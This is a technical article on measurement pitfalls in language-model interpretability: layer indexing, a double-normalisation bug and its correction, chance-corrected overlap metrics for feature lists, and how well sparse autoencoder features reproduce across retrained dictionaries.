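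Two models also may not do the same thing at the same relative depth. For each of four base models, Tsatsos looked for the layer where the activations best separated safe prompts from unsafe ones. Counting from 0, the median choices were layers 18, 17, 40 and 43, in models with 28, 32, 48 and 64 blocks. These layers are about 68%, 56%, 85% and 69% of the way through the models. Some of this spread is probably noise, since the choice for Llama-3.1-8B alone ranged from layer 12 to layer 23 depending on which prompts Tsatsos held out.

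### A paper that normalised the final state twice

*On the Tip of the Tongue* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) studies factual questions that language models answer wrongly even though the correct answer can be decoded from their intermediate states. An appendix to the current version describes an extraction error in an earlier version. The code took the last entry of `hidden_states`, which the model had already normalised, and normalised it again before applying the unembedding.

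It may seem that normalising a vector twice should do nothing. That would be true if the step only rescaled the vector to a standard length, but it also multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. In the models that Ruscio and Thompson studied, the normalisation has the form

N(h) = g ⊙ h / rms(h)

where rms(h) is the root mean square of the coordinates, g is the list of gains and ⊙ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. Applying it twice gives

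N(N(h)) = g ⊙ g ⊙ h / rms(g ⊙ h)

so the second pass applies the gains again. Suppose that h = (3, 2), g = (1, 1.4), and each of two tokens gets its logit from one coordinate. After one normalisation, the logits are in the ratio 3 to 2.8 and the first token wins. After two, the ratio is 3 to 3.92 and the second token wins. If all the gains were equal, the second pass would not change the ranking.

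To measure the damage, Ruscio and Thompson rebuilt each model's logits from the extracted state on 50 questions and compared them with the logits from an ordinary run:

| Model | Same top token, normalised twice | Same top token, normalised once | Logit correlation, normalised twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16% | 98% | 0.956 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 56% | 98% | 0.954 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64% | 98% | 0.953 |
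| Llama-3.1-8B | 72% | 100% | 0.970 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 78% | 96% | 0.986 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 84% | 98% | 0.988 |
| Mistral-7B | 84% | 98% | 0.971 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 88% | 96% | 0.988 |

Checking the correlations would have been a poor way to detect the distortion. In Qwen2.5-3B, the distorted logits had a correlation of 0.956 with the real ones, but the top token matched on only 8 of the 50 questions.

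The error affected a central experiment. Ruscio and Thompson edited the final state to give the correct answer as much support as correct answers typically get when the model succeeds, then checked whether it became the top choice. In the earlier version, the edit almost never worked for Qwen2.5-3B. They had concluded that models are either "answer-limited", where the correct answer has too little support, or "alternative-limited", where a competing answer has too much.

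They have withdrawn that division. In the corrected version, the edit works for 90.7% of Qwen2.5-3B's failures, and for between 83.0% and 92.2% across all eight models. Instead of using two groups, they calculate for each question whether the original wrong answer would still score higher than the correct one after the edit. This is true of 7.3% to 16.4% of failures. The calculation predicts the edit's outcome almost perfectly, but only because it follows from the algebra of the edit, so it doesn't explain why a model failed.

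We can't attribute the whole change to the normalisation, as Ruscio and Thompson acknowledge, because they changed much else at the same time:

- They replaced prompts without examples with prompts containing three, because some models had been starting with a filler word instead of the answer.
- They applied the edits at a different point and only to failures, and tested them during text generation as well as offline.
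- They replaced a test that added up the contributions of components with one that runs the network on transplanted activations. As a result, they no longer locate the effect in the late layers, because activations from the middle of the network can also restore the correct choice.
- They estimated the average final state from all the questions instead of only the failures.
- They fixed the rule for marking answers, which had counted an empty answer as correct. This changed the labels of 10 to 16 of the 500 questions per model.
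- They decoded the intermediate states with three methods instead of relying mainly on one, dropped an analysis of word frequency during training, and added five Qwen3 models.

Rerunning the original experiment with only the normalisation fixed would isolate its effect. Some of the newer results are also still provisional. In the runs on the original eight models, the code matched records by question text, so a repeated question could be given another record's layer number.

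### Rebuilding the model's output

Ruscio and Thompson's comparison works as a general check. A researcher extracts a state, applies the rest of the model to it exactly once and compares the result with an ordinary run on the same input. For the final state, the rest of the model is the unembedding, preceded by the final normalisation if the model hasn't already applied it. The check needs only a few dozen prompts and would have exposed the double normalisation immediately.

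A vector from an earlier hook point must pass through the remaining blocks to produce logits. The older TransformerLens loader can start a run from a supplied residual stream with start_at_layer. A vector for Gemma Scope's layer 2 is the output of block 2, so the run should start at block 3. If the researcher used the output of block 1 instead, the run would skip block 2 and the logits would generally be wrong.

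The match doesn't have to be perfect. Ruscio and Thompson ran their models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that represents values between 16 and 32 only in steps of 0.125. In their Qwen3 runs, the largest logit errors were between 0.06 and 0.12, about what rounding would produce for logits in that range or somewhat larger. Wherever the top token still differed, the model's own logits were exactly tied. For the original eight models, they suggest precision as a possible cause of the mismatches but did not keep the data needed to confirm it.

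A state can also pass the check and still be wrong for a particular SAE. Centring the residual stream doesn't change the model's predictions, so a centred state still reproduces them and passes, even if the SAE was built for uncentred states. A better test here is whether the SAE reconstructs the vectors about as well as its developers reported. In the toy example, centring raises the squared reconstruction error from 0.01 to about 0.36.

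Rebuilding the output can also fail because of a fault that arises after the layer being studied, as it would have in an additional test by Li and colleagues. They ran 870 short statements through an 8-bit version of Qwen. For all 870, the model returned infinite or undefined numbers in the final state and the output scores, although every vector from the layer they were studying was finite. For the two inputs they traced directly, the fault arose inside the last block.

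### Two clear statements of a convention

Li and colleagues describe their Qwen layer in only two sentences, which give the number of blocks, the chosen block, the fact that the blocks are numbered from 0, and the matching entry of hidden_states. A reader can work out any one of the last three from the other two, and so can catch a mistake in one of them.

Tsatsos explains that the code drops entry 0 of hidden_states and numbers the remaining layers from 0, so layer j is the residual stream after j + 1 blocks. The last layer is an exception because it is normalised, which Tsatsos says affects only one result. In one of the eight rounds of testing on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the selection procedure chose layer 27, the last one. Repeating the analysis with one fixed layer per model, which avoids layer 27, gave similar results.

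Tsatsos checked the layer-numbering convention in the source code of Transformers version 5.19.0, but reports that the installation script did not fix a version. The hosted service that ran the experiments had version 5.20.1 when Tsatsos looked afterwards, so the exact version used for the results is uncertain.

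## How list length and sample size change an overlap percentage

Two researchers who use the same model, dictionary and hook point can compare lists of latents by index. Work on such lists usually calls the items features, whether they are latents, genes or other variables. The lists are often top-K lists, which contain the K highest-ranked features under some score. For example, one researcher runs chemistry prompts, averages each feature's activation over them and keeps the 100 features with the highest averages. A colleague does the same with different chemistry prompts, and they report the percentage of features the two lists share.

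An overlap percentage depends on the formula, the length of the lists and the number of prompts, even when the model and the topic stay the same. If the lists come from different dictionaries, it also depends on the rule used to match their features.

### The choice of denominator

Suppose that two top-100 lists share 60 features. The overlap share is the number of shared items divided by the size of one list, or 60% here. The Jaccard index divides by the number of items that appear in either list. That number is 140, so the Jaccard index is 43%. For lists of equal length, an overlap share s corresponds to a Jaccard index of

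J = s / (2 − s)

so readers can convert one into the other, provided the paper says which one it reports.

Lists of different lengths leave more room for confusion. If a list of 100 and a list of 400 share 80 features, there are at least five defensible answers:

| Denominator | Size | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| The shorter list | 100 | 80% |
| The geometric mean of the two sizes | 200 | 40% |
| The average of the two sizes (Dice index) | 250 | 32% |
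| The longer list | 400 | 20% |
| All items in either list (Jaccard index) | 420 | 19% |

The geometric mean is less common, but *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) uses it to define how many features two networks share. The Jaccard index of 19% is also closer to its maximum than it looks, because the index would be only 25% even if the longer list contained all of the shorter one.

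The choice of denominator sometimes makes little difference to the conclusion. Ein-Dor and colleagues (2004) found that two published lists of genes related to breast cancer survival, one of 456 genes and the other of 231, had 17 genes in common. The overlap is low whether it is measured as a share of the shorter list (7.4%), a share of the longer list (3.7%) or a Jaccard index (2.5%).

Biologists have had the same problem with "percentage identity", a common measure of how similar two proteins are. To calculate it, they line up the two chains of amino acids, leave gaps where one chain has no counterpart to the other, and count the positions that match. *Rock, Paper, Scissors*, which compares related genes across species, gives this made-up example:

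| Human | A | W | V | A | – | T | F | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimp | – | W | V | R | Y | T | F | D |

Five positions match. *Rock, Paper, Scissors* divides by the seven amino acids in the human sequence, which gives 71%. Dividing by the six positions where both sequences have an amino acid gives 83%, and dividing by all eight columns gives 62.5%.

*Quantification of the variation in percentage identity for protein sequence alignments* (Raghava and Barton, 2006) applied four denominators to 1,028 pairs of real proteins. All four gave the same percentage for only 20 pairs, and for one pair the results differed by 11.5 percentage points. Changing the alignment program could change the result by up to 14.6 points, and changing both the program and the denominator could change it by about 22. Papers rarely stated which method they had used.

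Instead of percentage identity, Raghava and Barton recommend a score that compares an alignment with chance. They shuffled each pair of sequences 100 times and measured how far the real alignment score exceeded the shuffled scores. For alignments made from the sequences alone, this measure had a correlation of 0.84 with the similarity of the proteins' three-dimensional structures, compared with 0.80 for the best version of percentage identity. Overlap percentages for feature lists also need to be compared with chance.

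### The overlap expected by chance

Take one top-K list from a dictionary of N features, and draw a second list of K features at random. Each feature drawn has a probability of K/N of being on the first list. Since there are K draws, the expected number of shared features is

K × K/N = K²/N

or K/N as a share of either list. For lists of different lengths, the expected number is K₁K₂/N. Putting K²/N into the Jaccard formula gives

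chance Jaccard = (K²/N) / (2K − K²/N) = K / (2N − K)

The formula gives a lower value than the average Jaccard index of random lists, because the index rises faster than the number of shared items. The difference is usually small; for top-10 lists from 250 features, the formula is about 5% too low.

Chance overlap depends heavily on the length of the lists. For a dictionary of 16,384 features:

| K | Shared by chance | Chance overlap share | Chance Jaccard |
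|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6 | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 61 | 6% | 3% |
| 8,192 | 4,096 | 50% | 33% |

A 50% overlap is strong evidence of agreement between two top-100 lists, but it is no evidence of agreement between two lists that each contain half the dictionary.

One way to correct for this is to report lift, the observed overlap divided by the overlap expected by chance. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026), a study of how stable automated label scores are, reports the lift of the Jaccard index because its experiments rank different numbers of features. Lift depends on which overlap measure is used. If two top-100 lists from the dictionary above share 60 features, the lift is 98 for the overlap share and 140 for the Jaccard index.

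The maximum lift also depends on K. For the overlap share, identical lists have a lift of N/K, which is 164 for top-100 lists but only 2 for lists of 8,192. When lists are short, one shared feature can produce a high lift. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest a Jaccard lift of at least 2 as a sign that a ranking is better than chance. With top-10 lists from 250 features, one shared feature gives a Jaccard lift of 2.6, and random lists share at least one feature 34% of the time. Van der Ben and colleagues average the lift over several pairs of lists, which makes a fluke less likely.

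Kuncheva (2007), in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, proposed a correction with a fixed maximum. If r is the number of shared features, the index is

(r − K²/N) / (K − K²/N)

The numerator is the excess over chance, and the denominator is the largest excess possible. Identical lists always score 1 and random lists score about 0. Kuncheva's example uses two rankings of ten features, which give these results at three list lengths:

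| K | Shared | Overlap share | Jaccard index | Kuncheva's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 67% | 50% | 0.52 |
| 4 | 2 | 50% | 33% | 0.17 |
| 9 | 8 | 89% | 80% | −0.11 |

The last row has the highest overlap percentage but the lowest index. Two lists that each contain nine of the same ten features must share at least eight, and random lists share 8.1 on average, so an overlap of eight is slightly below chance.

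For short lists from a large dictionary, correcting for chance hardly changes the overlap share. If two top-100 lists from a dictionary of 16,384 features have 60 in common, their index is 0.598, almost the same as their overlap share of 0.60. Their lift of 98 shows that chance is a very poor explanation of the overlap, whereas the index shows how far the lists are from perfect agreement.

Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, compared 15 measures of this kind. The Jaccard index, the Dice index and the overlap share all lacked a correction for chance. Nogueira and colleagues extended Kuncheva's index to any number of lists, which may have different lengths. For M lists with an average length of k, let p be the share of lists that contain a particular feature. Their measure is

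1 − [average over all N features of p(1 − p) × M/(M − 1)] / [(k/N)(1 − k/N)]

Nogueira and colleagues measure stability by subtracting a ratio from one. The numerator is small when most features are on nearly all the lists or nearly none, and the denominator is the numerator's expected value for random lists. When all the lists have the same length, the measure equals the average of Kuncheva's index over every pair of lists. Nogueira and colleagues also warn that, with so many stability measures available, researchers may be tempted to report the one that makes their method look most stable.

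### What counts as chance

All of these corrections depend on N, which shouldn't always be the size of the dictionary. Van der Ben and colleagues sampled 2,000 latents at random from an SAE for the language model Apertus-8B to get about 250 that were active on their text. The inactive latents had no examples to label or score, so they could not have entered a top-10 list. If two such lists share two latents, the lift of the overlap share is 5 with N = 250 but 40 with N = 2,000.

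Inactive features can also inflate the overlap. Suppose only 5,000 of 16,384 features are active in each run and a researcher asks for the top 8,192. The remaining 3,192 places go to features tied at zero. If the software breaks ties by index, it will fill those places with mostly the same features in both runs.

Even with the right N, the formulas assume that every feature is equally likely to be on a list. In *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?*, Fetanat (2026) withdrew an argument that relied on a similar assumption. Fetanat had trained a language model to write code, using two training seeds, and recorded which test problems had a different outcome after training. Fetanat first argued that the two sets of changed problems overlapped too much for the changes to be noise. But the calculation treated every problem as equally likely to change, although problems that a model almost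 always or almost never solves rarely do.

The formula K²/N can greatly underestimate the overlap that noise produces. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 problems never change and that each of the other 100 independently has a 50% chance of changing in each run. About 50 problems change in each run, and about 25 change in both. The formula predicts an overlap of only 2.5, so noise alone produces a lift of 10.

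Some features are likewise active on almost any text. A better baseline for the two chemistry lists is therefore a third list from prompts on another topic, such as cooking. If the chemistry lists share 60 features with each other and 45 with the cooking list, most of their overlap has little to do with chemistry.

### How the number of prompts limits the overlap

Two runs can disagree simply because neither measured the feature scores precisely. We can estimate how much by assuming that each feature has a true score, which is its average over an unlimited number of prompts. We use units in which the true scores have a variance of 1 across features. On any one prompt, the measured score is the true score plus random noise with a variance of 10. Averaging over n prompts reduces the noise variance to 10/n.

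In two runs with separate prompts, each feature has the same true score but independent noise. The two sets of measured scores therefore have a covariance of 1, and each has a variance of 1 + 10/n. Their correlation is

r = 1 / (1 + 10/n)

or 0.5 with 10 prompts, 0.8 with 40 and 0.9 with 90.

To turn this correlation into an overlap, assume that the true scores and the noise follow normal distributions and that each run keeps the top half of the features. We can then draw the features as a round cloud of points on a plane. Each run keeps the points on one side of a straight line through the centre, and the two lines meet at an angle θ, where cos θ = r. The runs agree on the points in a wedge of 180° − θ, out of the 180° that each one keeps. The overlap share is

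1 − θ/180° = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. When r = 0.5, θ is 60° and the wedge is 120°, so the runs share two-thirds of their features. The full results are 67% with 10 prompts, 80% with 40 and 86% with 90.

The true scores are identical in both runs, so all of the disagreement in this example comes from noise. Halving the disagreement takes about four times as many prompts, and an overlap of 95% would take roughly 800 prompts per run. If one paper reports an overlap of 67% and another reports 86%, the features in the second may be no more stable than those in the first.

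Small samples also hide real differences. Suppose the researcher compares two topics whose true scores have a correlation of 0.9. With unlimited prompts, their top halves would overlap by 86%, compared with 100% for identical topics. With 10 prompts each, they would overlap by 65%, which is hard to distinguish from the 67% for identical topics. The researcher therefore needs to compare the overlap between two topics with the overlap between two runs on the same topic, using the same number of prompts.

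The noise variance of 10 is only an example, but researchers can estimate the real value by splitting their prompts in half and correlating the two sets of scores. Suppose each half has 50 prompts and the correlation is 0.7. Solving 0.7 = 1/(1 + v/50) gives a noise variance v of about 21. Two runs with 100 prompts each would then have a correlation of about 0.82, and the top halves of their ranked lists would overlap by about 81%.

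Genetics provides real examples because researchers often select the top genes from small samples of patients. In *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy*, Kim (2009) pooled data on 1,372 breast cancer patients, drew random samples, and listed the 100 genes most strongly associated with survival in each. The lists overlapped by an average of 1.33% with 100 patients per sample and 16.56% with 600. Independent studies of 600 patients would probably agree less, because two samples of that size from the same pool share about 262 patients. Kim also cites a mathematical model which predicts that a 50% overlap would require 2,000 to 3,000 patients.

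The amount of noise varies by question. *Quantifying stability in gene list ranking across microarray derived clinical biomarkers* compared gene lists for several patient characteristics and found that sample size mattered for some but had only a minor effect for others.

Gene lists with low overlap can still lead to similar predictions. Kim also trained classifiers to predict whether a patient's cancer would return or spread within five years. Classifiers trained on different samples of 100 patients agreed on 83% of their predictions, even though top-100 gene lists from samples of that size shared almost no genes. The activity of many genes rises and falls together, so different genes can carry much the same information. High agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, though, and even with 500 training patients the best method was wrong 35% of the time.

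Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, found a similar gap in a large study of tabular data. Interpretations, such as rankings of the most important variables, changed more between random splits of the data than the models' predictions did. More accurate models did not have more stable interpretations.

### Why shorter lists can overlap less or more

The formula with the arcsine applies only when each list contains half of the features. Calculating the overlap numerically for shorter lists, with the same assumptions and a dictionary of 16,384 features, gives:

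| Prompts per run | Top 8,192 | Top 1,638 (10%) | Top 164 (1%) | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% | 32% | 13% | 11% |
| 40 | 80% | 56% | 38% | 35% |
| 90 | 86% | 69% | 54% | 52% |

Shorter lists overlap less because reaching the very top takes luck as well as a high true score, and the luck doesn't carry over to the second run. With 10 prompts, the correlation between runs is 0.5. A feature that scores 3 standard deviations above the mean in the first run will, on average, score only 1.5 above it in the second, which is below the top-100 cut-off of about 2.5.

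Shortening the lists also moves the measures in different directions. With 10 prompts, going from 8,192 entries to 100 reduces the overlap share from 67% to 11% and Kuncheva's index from 0.33 to 0.10, but increases the lift from 1.3 to about 18. A researcher could correctly describe the shorter lists as either less stable or much further above chance.

The pattern changes if a few features score far higher than the rest. Suppose 20 of the 16,384 features have a true score of 10, while the others follow the same normal distribution as before. With 10 prompts per run, these 20 features take the first 20 places almost every time, so top-20 lists overlap by about 100%. Top-100 lists share these 20 features but only about 8 of their other 80, so they overlap by about 28%. The overlap rises again to 67% for lists of 8,192.

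Kuncheva found a milder version of this in a spam-detection data set with 57 measurements of each email. Each of ten runs of a selection procedure added measurements one at a time, choosing whichever most improved a classifier. When the procedure averaged 100 noisy estimates for each choice, every run chose the frequency of the dollar sign first, but the runs agreed less on later choices. Averaging only 10 estimates gave less stable lists, as we would expect from the effect of sample size.

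A single correlation therefore doesn't measure how much two rankings agree at the top. *Tails of Copulas*, a paper from the Casualty Actuarial Society, discusses functions that describe properties such as "tail concentration", or how strongly two variables are related at their extremes. For feature lists, the simplest equivalent is a graph of the overlap at many values of K. It would reveal a small group of dominant features and show whether the chosen K gives an unusually high or low overlap.

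### Uncertainty in a single overlap

If two top-10 lists share six features, the overlap share is 60%, but how precise is that? One rough answer treats the ten features as ten independent trials and uses the Wilson interval, a standard 95% interval for a proportion. For an observed proportion p from K trials, it is

[p + z²/(2K) ± z √(p(1 − p)/K + z²/(4K²))] / (1 + z²/K)

with z = 1.96. For six out of ten, the interval runs from 31% to 83%. For 60 out of 100 it runs from 50% to 69%.

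This is a useful warning about very short lists, but features are not independent trials. A list has a fixed length, so a feature can enter only if another drops out. Features with related meanings also tend to respond to the same prompts, so one unusual prompt can move a whole group up or down. If the ten features move in two groups of five, the number of independent trials is closer to two than ten, and the interval is too narrow. The interval can also be too wide, for example when the same six features score far above the rest on every set of prompts, because the lists will then always share at least six.

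The researcher sampled the prompts, so it makes more sense to resample those. The researcher saves every feature's score on every prompt. For each list, they draw n prompts at random from the original n, allowing repeats, then recalculate each feature's average score and make a new top-K list. They compare the two new lists and repeat the process perhaps 1,000 times. This method, called the bootstrap, preserves the relationships between features' scores because all the scores for a prompt are drawn together. If both lists came from the same prompts, as in a comparison of two models, each repetition should use the same redrawn prompts for both.

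The spread of the bootstrap results indicates how uncertain the overlap is, but their average is too low, because the original averages already contain noise and redrawing the prompts adds about as much again. In the example with 40 prompts per run, the expected overlap of the top halves is 80%, but the redrawn lists would overlap by only about 73%. Redrawing both lists from a single run makes the overlap too high, because both lists share that run's noise. The overlap would be about 81% instead of 80% with 40 prompts, and about 73% instead of 67% with 10.

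Separate sets of prompts avoid both biases. A researcher with 400 prompts could divide them into ten sets of 40, make a list from each and average the overlap over all 45 pairs. The pairs are not independent, since each list appears in nine of them. Nogueira and colleagues provide an interval for their measure that treats the lists as independent but allows the features to be related in any way. They apply it to bootstrap lists, which all reuse one data set, so making more bootstrap lists narrows the interval without adding information about new data.

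The resampling also has to match the source of uncertainty. Fetanat bootstrapped intervals for how similarly different scoring methods ranked eight models, but redrew the models instead of the 1,819 test problems, so, as Fetanat points out, the intervals leave out uncertainty from the choice of problems. For features, redrawing individual tokens would be a similar mistake, because tokens from the same prompt are related.

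Resampling can also show which features are reliable. *Interpretation of microarray data in cancer* describes a reanalysis of a study of 97 patients. The researchers drew 78 of the patients at random 500 times and listed the 50 genes most correlated with the outcome each time. Any two draws shared about 63 patients, but 564 different genes still appeared on at least one list. Only 14 of the 70 genes published in the original study were on more than half of the lists, and so were 10 genes it had not published. These frequencies are more informative than a single overlap percentage because they separate the genes that appear on nearly every list from those that depend on which patients were drawn.

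### Features that never appear in the sample

No amount of resampling will recover a feature that was never active. If a feature fires on average once per 100,000 tokens, the probability that it never fires in a sample of 100,000 is

(1 − 1/100,000)^100,000 ≈ e⁻¹ ≈ 37%

Reducing the chance of missing a feature this rare to 5% takes about 300,000 tokens. Kendiukhov's test for alive latents used 100,000 token positions, so it would miss such a feature more than a third of the time.

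Suppose two researchers each list every feature that was active in their own sample of 100,000 tokens. Among features this rare, each researcher would find about 63%, and 40% would be on both lists. The overlap share would be 63% and the Jaccard index 46%, even if they used the same model and dictionary and drew their text from the same source.

This calculation treats tokens as independent, but features often fire several times in one passage. If a feature fires on ten tokens at a time, once per million tokens, its average rate is still one in 100,000, but a sample of 100,000 tokens would miss it about 90% of the time.

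### Giving more weight to the top of the list

The measures so far ignore order within a list, so swapping the 1st and 100th features changes nothing. Rank-biased overlap (RBO) gives more weight to agreement near the top. As *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (2024) explains, it starts from the agreement at each depth d, written A(d), which is the overlap share of the two top-d lists. RBO is a weighted average of these:

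RBO = (1 − p) × [A(1) + p A(2) + p² A(3) + …]

The researcher chooses p, called the persistence, between 0 and 1. *Assessing Efficiency-Effectiveness Tradeoffs in Multi-Stage Retrieval Systems Without Using Relevance Judgments* (2015) describes p as the probability that someone reading down both lists continues from one rank to the next. The reader therefore stops after 1/(1 − p) ranks on average, which is 2 for p = 0.5, 10 for p = 0.9 and 20 for p = 0.95.

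The choice of p can reverse a comparison. Suppose that lists A and B have the same first three features in the same order, but their next seven are all different. Lists C and D have different features in the first three places, followed by the same seven in the same order. The overlap share at depth ten is 30% for A and B and 70% for C and D. If the agreement stays at those levels further down, RBO gives:

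| p | A and B | C and D |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

A and B are more similar when p is 0.5 or 0.9, but C and D are more similar when it is 0.95.

The score also depends on how unseen ranks are treated. A common alternative is to count only agreement down to the last listed rank, which *Don't Measure Once* (2026), a paper on measuring visibility in AI search results, describes as a conservative lower bound. With p = 0.9, more than a third of the total weight lies beyond rank ten, so two identical top-10 lists would score only 0.65. Two identical top-100 lists would score almost exactly 1.

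## How many features return when a dictionary is retrained

Indices don't carry over when someone retrains an SAE, so a researcher comparing the two dictionaries first has to work out which new latents correspond to which old ones. The matching rule is the procedure and threshold for doing this.

### Pairing up two dictionaries

Most matching rules start from the cosine similarity of two decoder vectors, a and b:

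cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine similarity between two latents' decoder vectors is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Researchers can calculate it from the weights alone. It also tends to agree with comparisons of when latents fire. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found that decoder similarity accounted for 87% of the variation in activation similarity among pairs with a cosine above 0.5.

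The simplest rule gives each latent its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary and counts a match if their cosine passes a threshold. Suppose that dictionaries A and B have three latents each, with these cosines:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| A3 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.10 |

With a threshold of 0.7, all three latents in A have a match, because A1 and A2 both match B1. Only two of the three latents in B have a match. The overlap is therefore 100% when measured as a share of A's latents and 67% as a share of B's.

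One-to-one assignment avoids this. The Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total cosine, which here is A1–B1, A2–B3 and A3–B2. The cosine between A2 and B3 is only 0.15, so the overlap is 67% in both directions. The drawback is that the running time grows with the cube of the dictionary size. EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo and Belrose work, reported in a blog post that matching dictionaries of 131,000 latents took eight hours and over 300 GB of memory.

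For real dictionaries of equal size, the two methods usually give similar results. Paulo and Belrose found that switching to nearest neighbours left their overlap essentially unchanged. Gerasimov and colleagues compared the sets of features matched by each method and found a Jaccard index of 0.978.

Paulo and Belrose add a stricter condition. They run the Hungarian algorithm separately on the decoder and encoder vectors, and count a feature as shared only if both runs pair the same two latents with a cosine of at least 0.7. Two latents that add the same direction to the reconstruction but respond to different activations would fail this test.

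### Where the 0.7 threshold comes from

Bussmann and Leask used a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7 in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* (2024) and called the choice somewhat arbitrary. They added latents from a 1,536-latent SAE, one at a time, to a 768-latent SAE. Of the 657 latents whose highest cosine similarity with any latent in the smaller SAE was 0.7 or lower, 628 reduced the smaller SAE's reconstruction error, which suggests they contributed something new. Of the 879 above 0.7, 598 increased the error, presumably because the smaller SAE already represented much the same thing.

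This argument gives different thresholds for different SAEs. Leask and colleagues used 0.7 for GPT-2 but 0.4 for two Gemma Scope SAEs, because the change from helpful to harmful came at a lower cosine similarity. EleutherAI also chose 0.7, but because it excluded over 99% of the latents whose encoder and decoder matchings disagreed.

A cosine similarity of 0.7 is a fairly loose match. The two vectors are about 46° apart, and only 49% of one vector's squared length lies along the other. If latent A matches B at 0.7 and B matches C at 0.7, A and C can be at right angles, so a chain of matches across several dictionaries can end at a latent unrelated to the first.

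### Could the matches be chance?

Chance was a serious problem for long top-K lists, but it can't explain cosines of 0.7. In d dimensions, the cosine of two random directions has a standard deviation of about 1/√d, or 0.036 for d = 768. The best of N random directions has a cosine of roughly

√(2 ln N / d)

which is 0.16 for N = 32,768. This formula runs slightly high, and a more exact calculation gives 0.15. Even among the billion or so pairs that two random dictionaries of this size contain, the probability that any pair reaches 0.7 is below 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

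Unrelated latents in real dictionaries, however, are more similar than random directions. In EleutherAI's comparison, pairs whose encoder and decoder matchings disagreed still had an average cosine of 0.33. Bussmann and Leask found a latent for "make sure" in the larger SAE that had no real counterpart in the smaller one. Its nearest neighbour there had a cosine of 0.35 and responded to words such as "suggest" and "note".

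A baseline matters more when a paper reports an average cosine instead of the share of features above a threshold. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of neural networks that solve physics equations, reports the average matched cosine alongside the same figure for two random dictionaries. A stricter control is to train SAEs on a model with random weights. When Gerasimov and colleagues did this with GPT-2, most of the stable features disappeared, but some of the remaining latents still received high-scoring labels.

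### Two SAEs that differ only in their starting weights

Paulo and Belrose released their study in January 2025 and published it at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026. For the main experiment, they trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the output of an MLP layer in Pythia-160M, a small open language model. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both SAEs, so the seed determined only the initial weights.

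The matched pairs fell into two groups, one with high cosines and one with low. Under the strict rule, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs and compared all 36 pairs. On average, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had an independent 42% chance of finding a counterpart in each new SAE, only 0.58⁸, or 1.3%, would have had none. Latents must therefore differ in how often they return, with some returning in most runs and others in almost none.

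The latents that fired most often tended to have counterparts in all eight other SAEs, while the rarest tended to have none. But there were many exceptions, including a sizeable group of unmatched latents that fired more often than the shared ones. Latents that appeared in more SAEs had better label scores on average, but some unmatched latents were still meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its label scored 0.865. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and a vague label about single characters. Paulo and Belrose picked this example because the contrast was large, so it doesn't indicate how common such latents are.

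They also varied the training:

- Larger dictionaries overlapped less.
- TopK SAEs that kept more latents active on each token overlapped less.
- Longer training increased the overlap.
- SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity.
- Overlap was roughly constant across the middle layers of Pythia-160M and lower in the earliest layers and the last.

Too little training could partly explain the effect of dictionary size. With k fixed, doubling the number of latents halves how often the average latent fires, so each has less data to learn from. But this can't be the whole explanation, because raising k reduces the overlap even though it makes the average latent fire more often.

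The 30% figure comes from SAEs with 131,000 latents on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which the paper calls Llama 3 in its abstract and Llama 3.1 in its methods. The model and dictionary were much larger than in the Pythia experiment, and the text was different, so the drop from 42% to 30% doesn't show the effect of any one of these differences alone.

Other work supports the effect of dictionary size. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) trained an SAE with only 15 latents five times and found an average match rate of 93.3%, or 14 of the 15. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared pairs of SAEs at three sizes:

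| Latents | k | Matched latents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 470 | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 32 | 3,564 | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 17,856 | 54.5% |

The largest SAEs also had a higher k, which probably contributed to their lower share of matched latents. The number of matched latents still rose 38-fold, so a researcher who wants as many reproducible features as possible would do better with the largest dictionary, if they could tell which features were reproducible.

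### How often each feature returns

The overlap between two SAEs doesn't show which features return every time a dictionary is retrained. If the overlap is 75%, every feature might return three times out of four, or three-quarters of the features might return every time and the rest never.

To distinguish these cases, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 latents, which they call features, and k = 64. The SAEs saw the same activations in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. The team chose one SAE as the anchor and checked each of its features against the other 95 SAEs, using nearest neighbours and a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. A feature's reappearance probability is then

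p = (number of SAEs with a match) / 95

The average was about 0.75. This is also the average overlap between the anchor and another SAE, so it can be compared with a pairwise percentage that uses the same rule.

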